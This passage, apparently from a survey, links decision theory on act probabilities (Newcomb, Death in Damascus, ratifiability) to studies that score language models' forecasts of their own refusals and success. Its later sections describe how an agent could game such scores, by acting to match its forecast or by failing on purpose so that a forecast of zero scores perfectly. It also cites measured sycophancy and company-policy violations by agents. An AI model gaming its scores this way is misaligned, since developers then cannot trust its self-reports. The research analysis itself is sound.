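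Exploration also doesn't give the developer a more informative forecast. An agent that would otherwise always skip can now honestly report a 1% chance of testing, with an expected Brier score of −0.0099, but the developer already knew the 1% because she set it.

### Which propositions are up to the agent?

Jeffrey's theory treats "it will rain" and "I will run the tests" alike. Both have a probability and a desirability, and the formula doesn't distinguish the one the agent can bring about from the one it can't. Jeffrey says an act is a proposition in the agent's power, but the person using the theory has to decide which propositions those are.

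In a chapter called "Endogenizing Control", Herrmann tries to recover the distinction from the agent's own credences and desires. He proposes that an agent sees something as under its control if the probability it gives that thing tracks how desirable it finds it. When the coding agent learns that testing would be better than skipping, it becomes more confident that it will test, but learning that rain would be welcome because the reservoirs are low doesn't make it more confident of rain.

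His precise condition for complete control applies to a set of alternatives, such as testing and skipping. For each alternative, there must be something the agent might learn that meets two requirements:

1. Given that fact, the alternative is more desirable than all the others.
2. Given that the agent *learns* the fact, the probability of the alternative is 1.

There must also be nothing the agent might learn that meets the first requirement for an alternative but not the second.

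The reviewer example satisfies this condition. If the agent learns that the change is risky, testing is worth 6 and skipping is worth 5, and the agent is certain to test. If the agent learns nothing, skipping is worth 10 and testing is worth 6, and the agent is certain to skip.

Herrmann's comparison depends on distinguishing a fact from the agent's learning it. If the reviewer always replied, the agent would always test risky changes, and skipping the test on a risky change would have no desirability to compare with 6. It has one only because the agent sometimes skips the test without knowing that the change is risky. Herrmann therefore stays within Jeffrey's theory and needs no probabilities conditional on impossible acts, but the agent must have some doubt about what it will learn.

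An agent can often only try to do something. Suppose the coding agent's command to start the tests fails 20% of the time. The probability that it tests a risky change is 0.4 in general, because it hears from the reviewer only half the time, but 0.8 once it learns that the change is risky. Herrmann's weaker condition requires only such a rise, provided that none of the other alternatives becomes more likely. He thinks the condition plausibly also fits Vavova's example, taken from Marušić, of a marathon runner, since she might back out even if she decides to run.

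Herrmann leaves open whether these conditions are enough for control, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Suppose a supervisor reads the reviewer's replies and runs the tests herself whenever the agent hears that a change is risky. If the agent knows this, its credence that the tests will run tracks how desirable they are, even though the supervisor controls them. Herrmann considers replacing ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, which measure how far one event would bring about another. This could rule out the supervisor case if the agent's learning that the change is risky didn't itself cause the tests to run. But if the supervisor saw only a copy of the reply that the agent forwarded automatically, the agent's learning might still count as a cause, even though the agent wouldn't be choosing anything.

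A developer could apply Herrmann's idea without measuring any desirabilities exactly. She could ask the agent for one forecast before the reviewer replies and another afterwards, and check whether the second moves towards the act that the reply favours. In the reviewer example, the agent's honest first forecast of testing is 0.25, with an average Brier score of −0.1875. Its second is 1 if the reviewer says the change is risky and 0 otherwise, so it always gets a perfect score of 0. Only the first forecast measures how well the agent can anticipate what it will learn.

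## How does an act's probability change while the agent deliberates?

The probability an agent assigns to an act can rise and fall as it compares its options, even if it learns nothing from outside. Usually this doesn't affect how much the options are worth. But if someone has already predicted the agent's choice and prepared for it, a change in this probability also changes what the agent expects those preparations to be, and therefore how much each option is worth. The agent then has to reconsider, so the forecast it gives a developer depends on how far it has reconsidered when the developer asks.

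### Deciding on an act and performing it

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey added a test for such cases. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best when the agent supposes she has decided to perform it. He needed the test because of Newcomb's problem. In the version in *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only A, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

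The news that she will take only A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the news that she will take both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. Jeffrey originally advised choosing the act with the highest desirability, which here means leaving box B. But her choice can't change what is in box A, and taking both always gets her a dollar more. Skyrms (1990) reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like this convinced Jeffrey that his advice needed correcting.

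Suppose Mary has decided to take only box A. The $10 is then probably in the box, which makes taking only A worth $9. Taking both boxes would be worth $10, so her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, box A is probably empty. Her decision is then ratifiable, because taking both is worth $2 and taking only A is worth $1.

To compare 9 with 10, Mary has to consider deciding on A alone and then taking both boxes. Jeffrey's test therefore needs the decision and the performance to be separate propositions, with some chance that the agent doesn't do what it decided, as when the coding agent's command to start the tests fails. The decision also has to provide all the evidence about the prediction. If the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, taking both boxes after deciding on one is a sign that box A is empty, and the value of 10 is too high. Skyrms notes that Jeffrey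 reported a difficulty of this kind from Bas van Fraassen, in which the agent plays a game against its own clone.

Skyrms defines ratifiability without relying on slips. He separates the agent's acts from the states of the world that it can't influence, such as the contents of the box. To test an act, the agent works out how likely each state is given that it performs the act, then uses those probabilities to value all its options. The act is ratifiable if no other option has a higher value. To use this definition, the agent must already know which states it can't influence.

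### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Ratifiability tests an act once the agent has settled on it. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms also modelled how an agent might get that far:

1. The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts.
2. From these it works out how likely each state is, and then the expected utility of each act.
3. It averages the expected utilities, weighting each by the act's current probability. The result is the value of the *status quo*.
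4. It raises the probability of acts that are better than the status quo and lowers the probability of acts that are worse.
5. It goes back to step 2 and repeats until nothing changes.

Anyone who thinks that deliberation crowds out prediction will object to step 1. Step 4 also needs a defence, since an agent can like an option without being likely to choose it. Joyce (2009) defends this step in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. He assumes that an agent becomes more motivated to perform an act when it learns that the act beats the status quo, that its present motives indicate its final ones, and that it tends to do what it is finally motivated to do.

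*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes several rules that Skyrms considered for step 4. Under one, the agent takes the amount by which an act beats the status quo, divides it by a constant *k*, and adds the result to the act's probability. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A larger *k* makes the probabilities change in smaller steps.

### Death in Damascus

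The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known test case in 1978. Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, as planned. Death's appointment book is written weeks in advance from reliable predictions of where each person will be.

In Fusco's version, the man is in the desert between the two cities and can go to either. Escaping is worth 10 to him and dying is worth 0. Let *p* be his probability of going to Damascus. If the predictions are perfect, *p* is also his probability that the book says Damascus. He can't change the book, so going to Damascus is worth 10(1 − *p*) to him and going to Aleppo is worth 10*p*.

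Suppose he starts with *p* = 0.6. Damascus is then worth 4 and Aleppo 6, and the status quo is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Aleppo is worth 1.2 more than the status quo. With *k* = 10, he adds 0.12 to the probability of Aleppo and rescales, so *p* falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.12 = 0.536. The book is now less likely to list Damascus, which makes Damascus more attractive. The next values of *p* are 0.516, 0.508 and 0.504. At ½ both cities are worth 5, so he has no reason to change his mind again.

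He may not get there if he changes his mind too abruptly. With *k* = 1, *p* goes from 0.6 to 0.27, then 0.83, then 0.13, so he swings more and more widely between the two cities. Armendt explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that an agent who adjusts continuously won't oscillate in this problem. An agent who adjusts in separate steps may oscillate, but he will still settle down if the steps shrink suitably over time.

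Neither city is ratifiable, since deciding on either one makes the other look better. Skyrms proves that if an agent is sure it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it will break any tie, it must be sure it will choose a ratifiable act. In Mary's problem, such an agent would be certain from the start that it would take both boxes. In Damascus, no agent can have both kinds of self-knowledge. If the man is sure he will do what is best but doesn't know how he will break a tie, the only probability he can consistently give each city is ½.

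The equilibrium is at ½ only because the two cities are equally attractive. If travelling to Aleppo lowers the payoff by 1, the values are equal when 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1, which gives *p* = 0.55.

An agent following Jeffrey's original advice would have nothing to revise. If he learns that he will go to Damascus, he also learns that he will die there, and the same is true of Aleppo, so each city is worth 0 whatever *p* is. Causal decision theory values both cities using the man's present credence about the book, which is why the act probabilities matter here.

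### When the prediction helps

Suppose the predictor is friendly and leaves a prize worth 10 in the city where she expects the man to go. This swaps the two values, so Damascus is worth 10*p* and Aleppo 10(1 − *p*). Whichever city he leans towards looks better, so he leans further towards it. The table uses *k* = 10 in both problems.

| Round | Death in Damascus | Friendly predictor, starting at 0.6 | Friendly predictor, starting at 0.4 |
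|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.630 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.695 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.728 | 0.272 |
| Limit | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Going to either city is ratifiable, and which one he settles on depends on his starting probabilities. If he starts at exactly ½, his probability stays at ½, but any initial inclination toward one city grows until he is certain he will go there.

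An agent's starting probabilities can also lead it to the smaller of two prizes. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the prediction was that she would go. The woman has collected money in Hoboken for years, so she starts out 75% confident that she will stay. The expected value of staying is therefore $7.50, and that of going is $3.75, so in Skyrms's model she becomes certain that she will stay. She would have ended up in Secaucus only if she had started out more than 40% confident of going.

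Fusco thinks this gives the starting point too much influence. On her view, the woman may choose any ratifiable act, even if its value looks low at first. If the woman sets out for Secaucus, then by the time she is nearly there she will be confident that the $15 is there and that going was better than staying. This seems reasonable as advice, but it makes her harder to predict. Under Skyrms's model, anyone who knew her starting credence could forecast her choice, whereas Fusco's view permits her to go or stay.

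### What a score measures at each stage

The coding agent could face either problem when choosing between two test servers instead of two cities. Suppose a scheduler accurately predicts which server the agent will use. If the scheduler then sends another heavy job to that server, the agent is in the same position as the man fleeing Death. If the scheduler clears that server for the agent instead, the agent is in the self-reinforcing case.

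If the developer asks for its probability of using the first server in the Damascus problem, an honest agent might answer 0.6 when it starts deliberating and 0.5 when it finishes. Skyrms says that an agent that sees at once that neither choice is ratifiable may as well forget about ratifiability and do what currently looks best, despite the regret it expects. An agent that followed this advice, starting from 0.6, would choose the second server and report 0. The developer therefore has to record when she asked, and she can't treat a change between two answers as a sign that one was dishonest.

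The agent's final forecast of ½ gets a Brier score of −0.25 whichever server it uses. An agent that knows only that there are two servers would also forecast ½ and get the same score. If a small penalty moves the equilibrium to 0.55, the score is −0.2025 if the agent uses the more probable server and −0.3025 if it uses the other. This difference still doesn't reflect how well the agent knew itself, because at equilibrium it has no reason to prefer either server.

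Scoring can also move the equilibrium, because the two options are tied there and any reward has some effect. Suppose the agent reports 0.6, the report is binding, and its Brier score has weight *w*. The report adds 0.2*w* to the value of using the first server relative to the second. The new equilibrium satisfies:

10(1 − *p*) + 0.2*w* = 10*p*

*p* = 0.5 + 0.01*w*

With a weight of 5, the equilibrium is 0.55. With a weight of 10, it is 0.6, which is the probability the agent reported, so making the report caused it to become accurate. At that weight, any other report would also become accurate. If the agent then acts with its equilibrium probabilities, the developer will find it perfectly calibrated whatever probabilities it reports to her.

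Scores are misleading in a different way in the self-reinforcing case. An agent that starts at 0.6 and ends up using the first server scores −0.16 for its first forecast, −0.074 for its forecast after four rounds, and 0 for its last. An agent that starts at 0.4 uses the second server and gets the same three scores. The forecasts improve because the agents are making up their minds, not because they have found better evidence about themselves. Two agents that start at 0.51 and 0.49 will do opposite things, and both can finish with perfect scores. These end points resemble the fixed points of a scored report, except that here the agent's private credence is enough to produce them.

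Calibration looks poor if the developer checks only the first forecasts. Every agent that starts at 0.6 will use the first server, so an event forecast at 60% happens every time. An agent that could predict the outcome of its deliberation would answer 1 immediately. An honest answer of 0.6 can therefore show that the agent hasn't yet thought the problem through.

### Arntzenius's mixed decisions

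At the end of the Damascus problem, the man has a probability of ½ for each city and no reason to prefer either. Arntzenius thinks the man has made a decision, though this isn't obvious. Arntzenius starts from the rule that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Choosing either city outright breaks this rule, because the man knows he will wish he had chosen the other.

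Arntzenius therefore allows *mixed decisions*. Hájek explains that making a mixed decision means ending rational deliberation with particular probabilities for one's acts. The man's decision is the state of mind in which he gives probability ½ to going to Damascus and ½ to going to Aleppo, and in that state neither city looks better to him.

This differs from tossing a coin. A coin toss would help only if Death couldn't predict it, and Armendt mentions a version of the story in which Death abandons his schedule to hunt down anyone who randomises. Armendt also warns against "solving" a problem by giving the agent an extra option. Fusco points out that Arntzenius doesn't need an extra option, because on Arntzenius's view decision theory recommends states of belief, so the agent need not be able to randomise.

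On this account, a developer who receives a report of ½ learns everything the agent has decided. One objection is that the man still has to go somewhere. Once he notices that he is riding towards Aleppo, his credence that Death is waiting there rises, and so does his regret. Under Arntzenius's theory, he seems to avoid regret about his state of mind but not about the journey.

Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) makes the more technical objection that, in many of the cases where philosophers have used mixed decisions, the proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers an alternative from Joyce, which involves a similar process of deliberation.

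### Joyce on what act probabilities are for

Spohn's simplest argument against act probabilities was that they make no difference to what an agent should choose. Joyce accepts this for Newcomb's problem. As Mary becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, she becomes more pessimistic about box A, but taking both is still better by a dollar. But in the Damascus case, the man's probability for his act affects his credence about the book, and that credence determines which city looks better. Hájek concludes that in such cases causal decision theory can't assign values to the options unless the agent has act probabilities.

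Joyce develops his account using a problem that Andy Egan proposed as a counterexample to causal decision theory. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. A brain lesion gives some people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so they miss. Joyce supposes that 30% of people in her position have the lesion, and that 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

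At first she gives the lesion a probability of 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Egan says that causal decision theory therefore tells her to shoot, which he considers irrational because most people who shoot have the lesion. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, replies that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Joyce instead denies that she should act on her first calculation. It tells her how to evaluate shooting at that moment, but two further conditions have to hold before she acts on it:

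- She has taken into account all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do.
- Her calculation is compatible with being confident that she will do what is best.

The first calculation fails both conditions. It gives shooting a probability of only 0.28, although shooting looks best. If she is confident that she will do what is best, she should expect to shoot. But then she should also think the lesion more likely, which makes shooting less attractive. She can meet both conditions only when the lesion has a probability of ½ and both acts have a value of 0.

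So far this is much like Arntzenius's account, but Joyce interprets the final probabilities differently. He treats an act probability as a prediction during deliberation, but at equilibrium as a measure of how strongly the agent leans towards the act. The agent believes that people with her motives perform the act with that probability, but she need not have the same credence about her own next act. Since the options are tied, she can pick one without judging it better than the others.

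Joyce also rejects the demand that an agent choose an act she won't regret. If no act is ratifiable, she will regret whatever she does, so regretting her choice doesn't mean it was wrong. He doesn't think randomising helps the assassin. If her coin has nothing to do with the lesion, deciding to toss it leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.3. Shooting outright is then worth 4 and tossing the coin only 2, so the coin toss isn't ratifiable either.

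One difficulty for Joyce is that the equilibrium may not fix a unique act probability. As the assassin becomes more inclined to shoot, she has to decide which of her other beliefs to keep. She could keep the 75% chance that she has the lesion if she shoots and the 12.5% chance if she doesn't. The lesion has a probability of ½ at equilibrium, so the probability of shooting would then be 0.6. Or she could keep the statistics about how often people shoot with and without the lesion, which would make it ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.4. Joyce leans towards the second method, which treats her as no exception to the statistics, but he admits that he has no principled argument against the first.

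Another objection is that, at equilibrium, the man in the desert values each city at 5, as if he had an even chance of escape, although he is certain that the book is right and that he will die. Suppose a merchant offers him, for a price of 1, a coin whose toss Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so under causal decision theory he should refuse. Yet half the travellers who buy the coin survive, and everyone who refuses it dies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use a counterexample from Arif Ahmed to argue that causal decision theory, even with Joyce's extension, has too limited a picture of how outcomes can depend on a choice.

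Joyce's reading of the final probabilities gives developers a reason not to score them as ordinary forecasts. If 28% of people in the assassin's position shoot, a forecast of 0.28 has an average Brier score of −0.202. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, the two possible results of her deliberation, average −0.216 and −0.304. The assassin would predict herself better by reporting the statistics she started with, but those probabilities don't satisfy Joyce's conditions for acting.

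## How have language models' forecasts of their own behaviour been scored?

Researchers usually ask a language model for its forecast in one run and observe its behaviour in another, so the model can't score well just by doing what it forecast. But a model can also predict its own behaviour from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, and in several recent studies outsiders predicted a model's behaviour about as well as the model did. Agents on long tasks need separate treatment because they often estimate their chances of success partway through, when the estimate may affect what they do next.

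### What a refusal forecast has to beat

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts, and a developer asks it beforehand how likely it is to refuse each one. If it knows only its overall refusal rate, it can answer 0.3 every time and get an average Brier score of −0.21. Its forecasts therefore have to score above −0.21 to show that it can tell which prompts it will refuse.

Even a score above −0.21 may not be evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose 50 of the prompts are so harmless that any assistant would answer them, and the model refuses 30 of the other 50. An outsider who could sort the prompts this way could forecast a refusal probability of 0 for the harmless prompts and 0.6 for the rest, for an average score of −0.12. Suppose the model instead forecasts 0 for the harmless prompts, 0.9 for 30 of the others and 0.15 for the remaining 20. If it refuses 27 of the 30 and 3 of the 20, it scores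 about −0.05. Its forecasts must have used some information that the outsider lacked, though a better-informed outsider might have had it too.

A model can also score well through conformity, which means acting as it forecast because it made the forecast. Suppose it gives the probability that it will refuse as 1 for 40 prompts and 0 for another 60. Without seeing these forecasts, it would refuse 25 of the 40 and 5 of the 60, so 20 forecasts would be wrong and it would score −0.20, hardly better than if it had always answered 0.3. If it sees its forecasts and follows them, it refuses all 40 and none of the 60, and gets a perfect score of 0, although its self-knowledge has not improved.

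A model might score well because it acts to match its forecast. To judge whether this could explain a score, we need to know whether the model saw the forecast when it acted and whether anyone rewarded it for accuracy, since a reward can make it act as it predicted. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without a forecast would test this directly.

### Can models predict their refusals?

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and on paraphrases of each. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, where it couldn't see its prediction. It got no reward for predicting correctly.

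| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct predictions, requests it refused 20–40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% |

An outsider could also predict these refusals well. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, with a third of the requests at level 3 and a sixth at each other level, and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If a model answers everything at levels 1 and 2 and refuses everything at level 5, a rule that predicts refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. That rule uses no information about the particular model, and it does as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than the rule at level 4, where it was wrong about 21% of the time and the rule would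 be wrong 43% of the time, but it lost this advantage by predicting refusals at level 3 that didn't happen.

The study has no outside predictor, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy came from self-knowledge. The accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals, where a model declines part of a request and helps with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80%.

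Accuracy is also a cruder measure than the Brier score, because it treats a 55% prediction of refusal the same as a 99% one. Gondil used the confidence ratings to check calibration separately. When they gave the highest rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time and Llama only 76.3%. Llama's predictions separated refusals from compliance quite well, but it predicted refusal far too often.

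### Does a model know more than an outsider?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes *privileged access* as a way of knowing one's own states that isn't open to other people, such as when a person can tell that she is hungry without watching what she does. An accurate report doesn't prove privileged access. In one experiment the paper describes, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But a different model could work out the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and reflecting on itself gave the first model no advantage in accuracy.

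*Looking Inward* (2024) reports the best-known test of privileged access in forecasting. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on its own past answers until it could predict features of its answers to new prompts, then trained a second model on the same record. If the record were the only source of information, both models should have predicted the first one equally well. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all now old models, each model predicted itself better than another model did. However, the method failed on longer responses, and models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion.

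*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of comparison. One model may be bad at imitating another because the two learned from different data or have different learning biases, which are reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer comparison would use a predictor nearly identical to the model it predicts. The study asked open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared their answers with the probabilities they assign to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from the models' similarity to each other.

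Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how their own answers would change in different circumstances. It also trained each model to judge the same kind of claims about the other. Both improved at predicting themselves, but each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence for self-knowledge. It measures how much a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will do. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had the advantage. However, the objection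 about similarity still applies because the explanations were compared with those from different model families.

### Predicting a later word or a later decision

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without training the models for it. In one task, a model had to predict a specified word among the first ten of its answer, without writing any reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 60.4% correct, and GPT-4o scored 55.8%. The other tasks included inferring which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given answer.

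Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). But the other models hadn't trained on the target's answers, so they had less information about it than the outside models in *Looking Inward* did. A model asked for the fourth word of its own answer can start from the words it is likely to write. Another model that starts from its own likely words will often be wrong simply because it would have phrased the answer differently. The result shows that models can predict their own wording, which is different from predicting how they tend to behave.

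A second task is closer to the coding agent's situation because the model makes its choice after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and let them reason at length in ten runs. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would choose each option. In separate runs, the models had to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose after reasoning. The researchers also collected "gut" answers, where the model chose without reasoning.

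The gut answer is a useful baseline because a model could do well by predicting that its reasoned choice will match its gut answer. Naphade and colleagues measured the gap between probability distributions with KL divergence, which is zero when they match. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut answers were.

One explanation is that the model had some access to where its reasoning would lead. Another is that being asked for a prediction made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the text when predicting than when giving a gut answer. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. One could test the second explanation by asking the model to think carefully and choose, without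 mentioning a prediction.

### Comparing a model with AI systems in general

Blandfort and Pawar used the widest range of baselines. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and three leading models with and without reasoning. For each type of behaviour, they measured how often a model showed it under different conditions and compared these rates with the model's predictions. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, and the conditions were school and university subjects.

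The main measure was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which shows whether a model can predict where it is more likely to misbehave. The score for a constant prediction was set to zero, so predicting only the model's average rate does not raise the score. The table gives average correlations for predictors with different information.

| Information given | The model on itself | The model on AI agents in general | Outsider |
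|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' reports on themselves) |
| The model's record under other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' predictions of themselves) |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself never gave the best result. The best single predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which required no questions and had a correlation of +0.53.

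Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to a model. The share was only about 4% in a test of capability, where models mostly struggle with the same subjects, but about 97% in tests of whether agents break a company's policy. Models still predicted their own behaviour poorly in the policy tests, so similarity between models doesn't explain their poor forecasts there.

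After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact questions still correlated slightly (+0.12) with the model's own behaviour. This could come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture. Leading models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than smaller models', although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

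Asking about "you" did change the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, which were 15 percentage points lower, on average, than when the question was about AI agents in general. A correlation doesn't penalise this, because a model that understates every rate by the same amount still puts the conditions in the right order. A Brier score would. If a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts, its score falls from −0.21 if it always forecasts 0.30 to −0.2325 if it always forecasts 0.15.

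### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. All four became better at predicting their acquiescence, or tendency to agree. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to +0.72. But the training also changed how much the models agreed, by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, so the records used for training no longer quite matched the models' behaviour.

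*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) makes a similar point about training models to report their internal states. Each update changes the weights, so labels collected earlier may be out of date. The paper recommends collecting new labels from the current model throughout training. This keeps the labels current, but it doesn't stop training from making the model's behaviour easier to predict.

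Blandfort and Pawar found evidence that fine-tuning can raise a model's self-prediction score partly by making its behaviour more typical. In a test of demographic discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after fine-tuning. The correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, a baseline that involves no self-prediction, rose too, by 0.12. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves a gain of 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. When they gave Llama the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, the same subtraction left no gain.

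That training made models better at predicting particular answers. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. But its predictions of its general tendencies hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may already represent features of its next answer while processing a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report them, whereas a single run doesn't represent how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. They didn't examine the models' internals to test this hypothesis.

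### Having a model of oneself and introspecting

A language model could learn from its training data that it usually refuses questions about explosives, and could predict this correctly without examining its internal states. Lindsey (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-model from introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state it describes. This influence must run inside the model, because a model that infers its state from its own earlier text is in the same position as an outside reader. The model must also represent the state *as* its own before reporting it.

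Lindsey tests for causal dependence by changing the internal state directly. He records the model's pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it during an unrelated conversation. He then asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the last of his requirements.

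These experiments suggest a stronger test than comparing a model with an outsider, though they don't themselves score forecasts of behaviour. A developer could change a model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activity, keep the text the same, and see whether the model's forecasts change too. An outsider who reads only the text couldn't detect the change. The developer would still have to check that the alteration hadn't separately shifted the forecast and the behaviour in the same direction, for instance by making the model more likely to write the word "refuse" in any context.

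### Forecasting success at each step

The coding agent may need to update its forecast as it works. It might give itself a 40% chance of fixing a bug at the start, 70% after finding the cause and 90% after writing the repair. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose scoring every one of these forecasts against the final outcome and taking a weighted average. Their usual weights decline steadily, so three steps get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With the Brier score, the agent in this example gets:

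−(½ × 0.6² + ⅓ × 0.3² + ⅙ × 0.1²) = −0.21 if it succeeds

−(½ × 0.4² + ⅓ × 0.7² + ⅙ × 0.9²) = −0.38 if it fails

The correct forecast at each step is the share of runs that would succeed if one restarted the agent many times from that point. Raghu and colleagues prove that a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting this probability at every step, if the rule for each step is strictly proper and the weights are positive and fixed in advance.

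A simpler method averages an agent's forecasts over the whole run and scores the result, but this can reward dishonesty. Suppose an agent honestly reports 0.5 at first and then learns that the probability is 0.8. Honestly reporting 0.8 at the second step would give an average of 0.65, but claiming 1 would give 0.75, which is closer to 0.8 and so has a better expected Brier score.

The proof for step-by-step forecasts, like the proof for a single Brier score, fails if the report affects the outcome, for example if a low forecast makes the agent give up. It therefore assumes a fixed *policy*, the way the agent chooses its actions. In the experiments, the agent had to write its reasoning, action, confidence and a short explanation at every step. It stated its confidence after the action, so the forecast couldn't affect that action, but it could affect later ones if it stayed in the text the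 agent read.

Raghu and colleagues also warn against using the score alone as a reward for the acting agent, because the agent might then change its behaviour as well as its forecasts. They recommend using the score to train a separate forecaster while the agent's policy stays fixed.

One study tested Gemma 4 31B on several benchmarks, including customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. In 201 runs, the model's stated confidence was mostly 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, these forecasts scored 5.66 points worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate. After a statistical correction to their scale, they scored 0.008 points better. The model's confidence therefore contained almost no information beyond its overall success rate.

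This correction barely changed AUROC, a common measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so lowering them all without changing their order doesn't affect it. A developer who uses AUROC to compare agents could therefore miss severe overconfidence.

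Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to forecast their success before, during and after a task, and found them overconfident at every stage. Forecasts made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards with more information, though the differences weren't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Agents may be too ready to approve a finished solution that looks plausible.

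*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a separate, read-only question to get the probability that a task can properly be completed. The acting agent doesn't use the answer when deciding what to do or when to stop, so it can't conform to the forecast.

### Rewarding the agent that acts

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards the acting agent for both its forecasts and its success at the task. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gets 1 point if it succeeds. Whether or not it succeeds, it also gets 1 − (*c* − *y*)² points for its forecast, where *c* is the probability of success it gave and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

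An agent could make its forecasts perfect by failing on purpose and always forecasting 0, so it's worth checking whether that pays. Leaving aside some smaller parts of the reward, an agent that succeeds with probability *p* and reports it honestly expects:

*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*²

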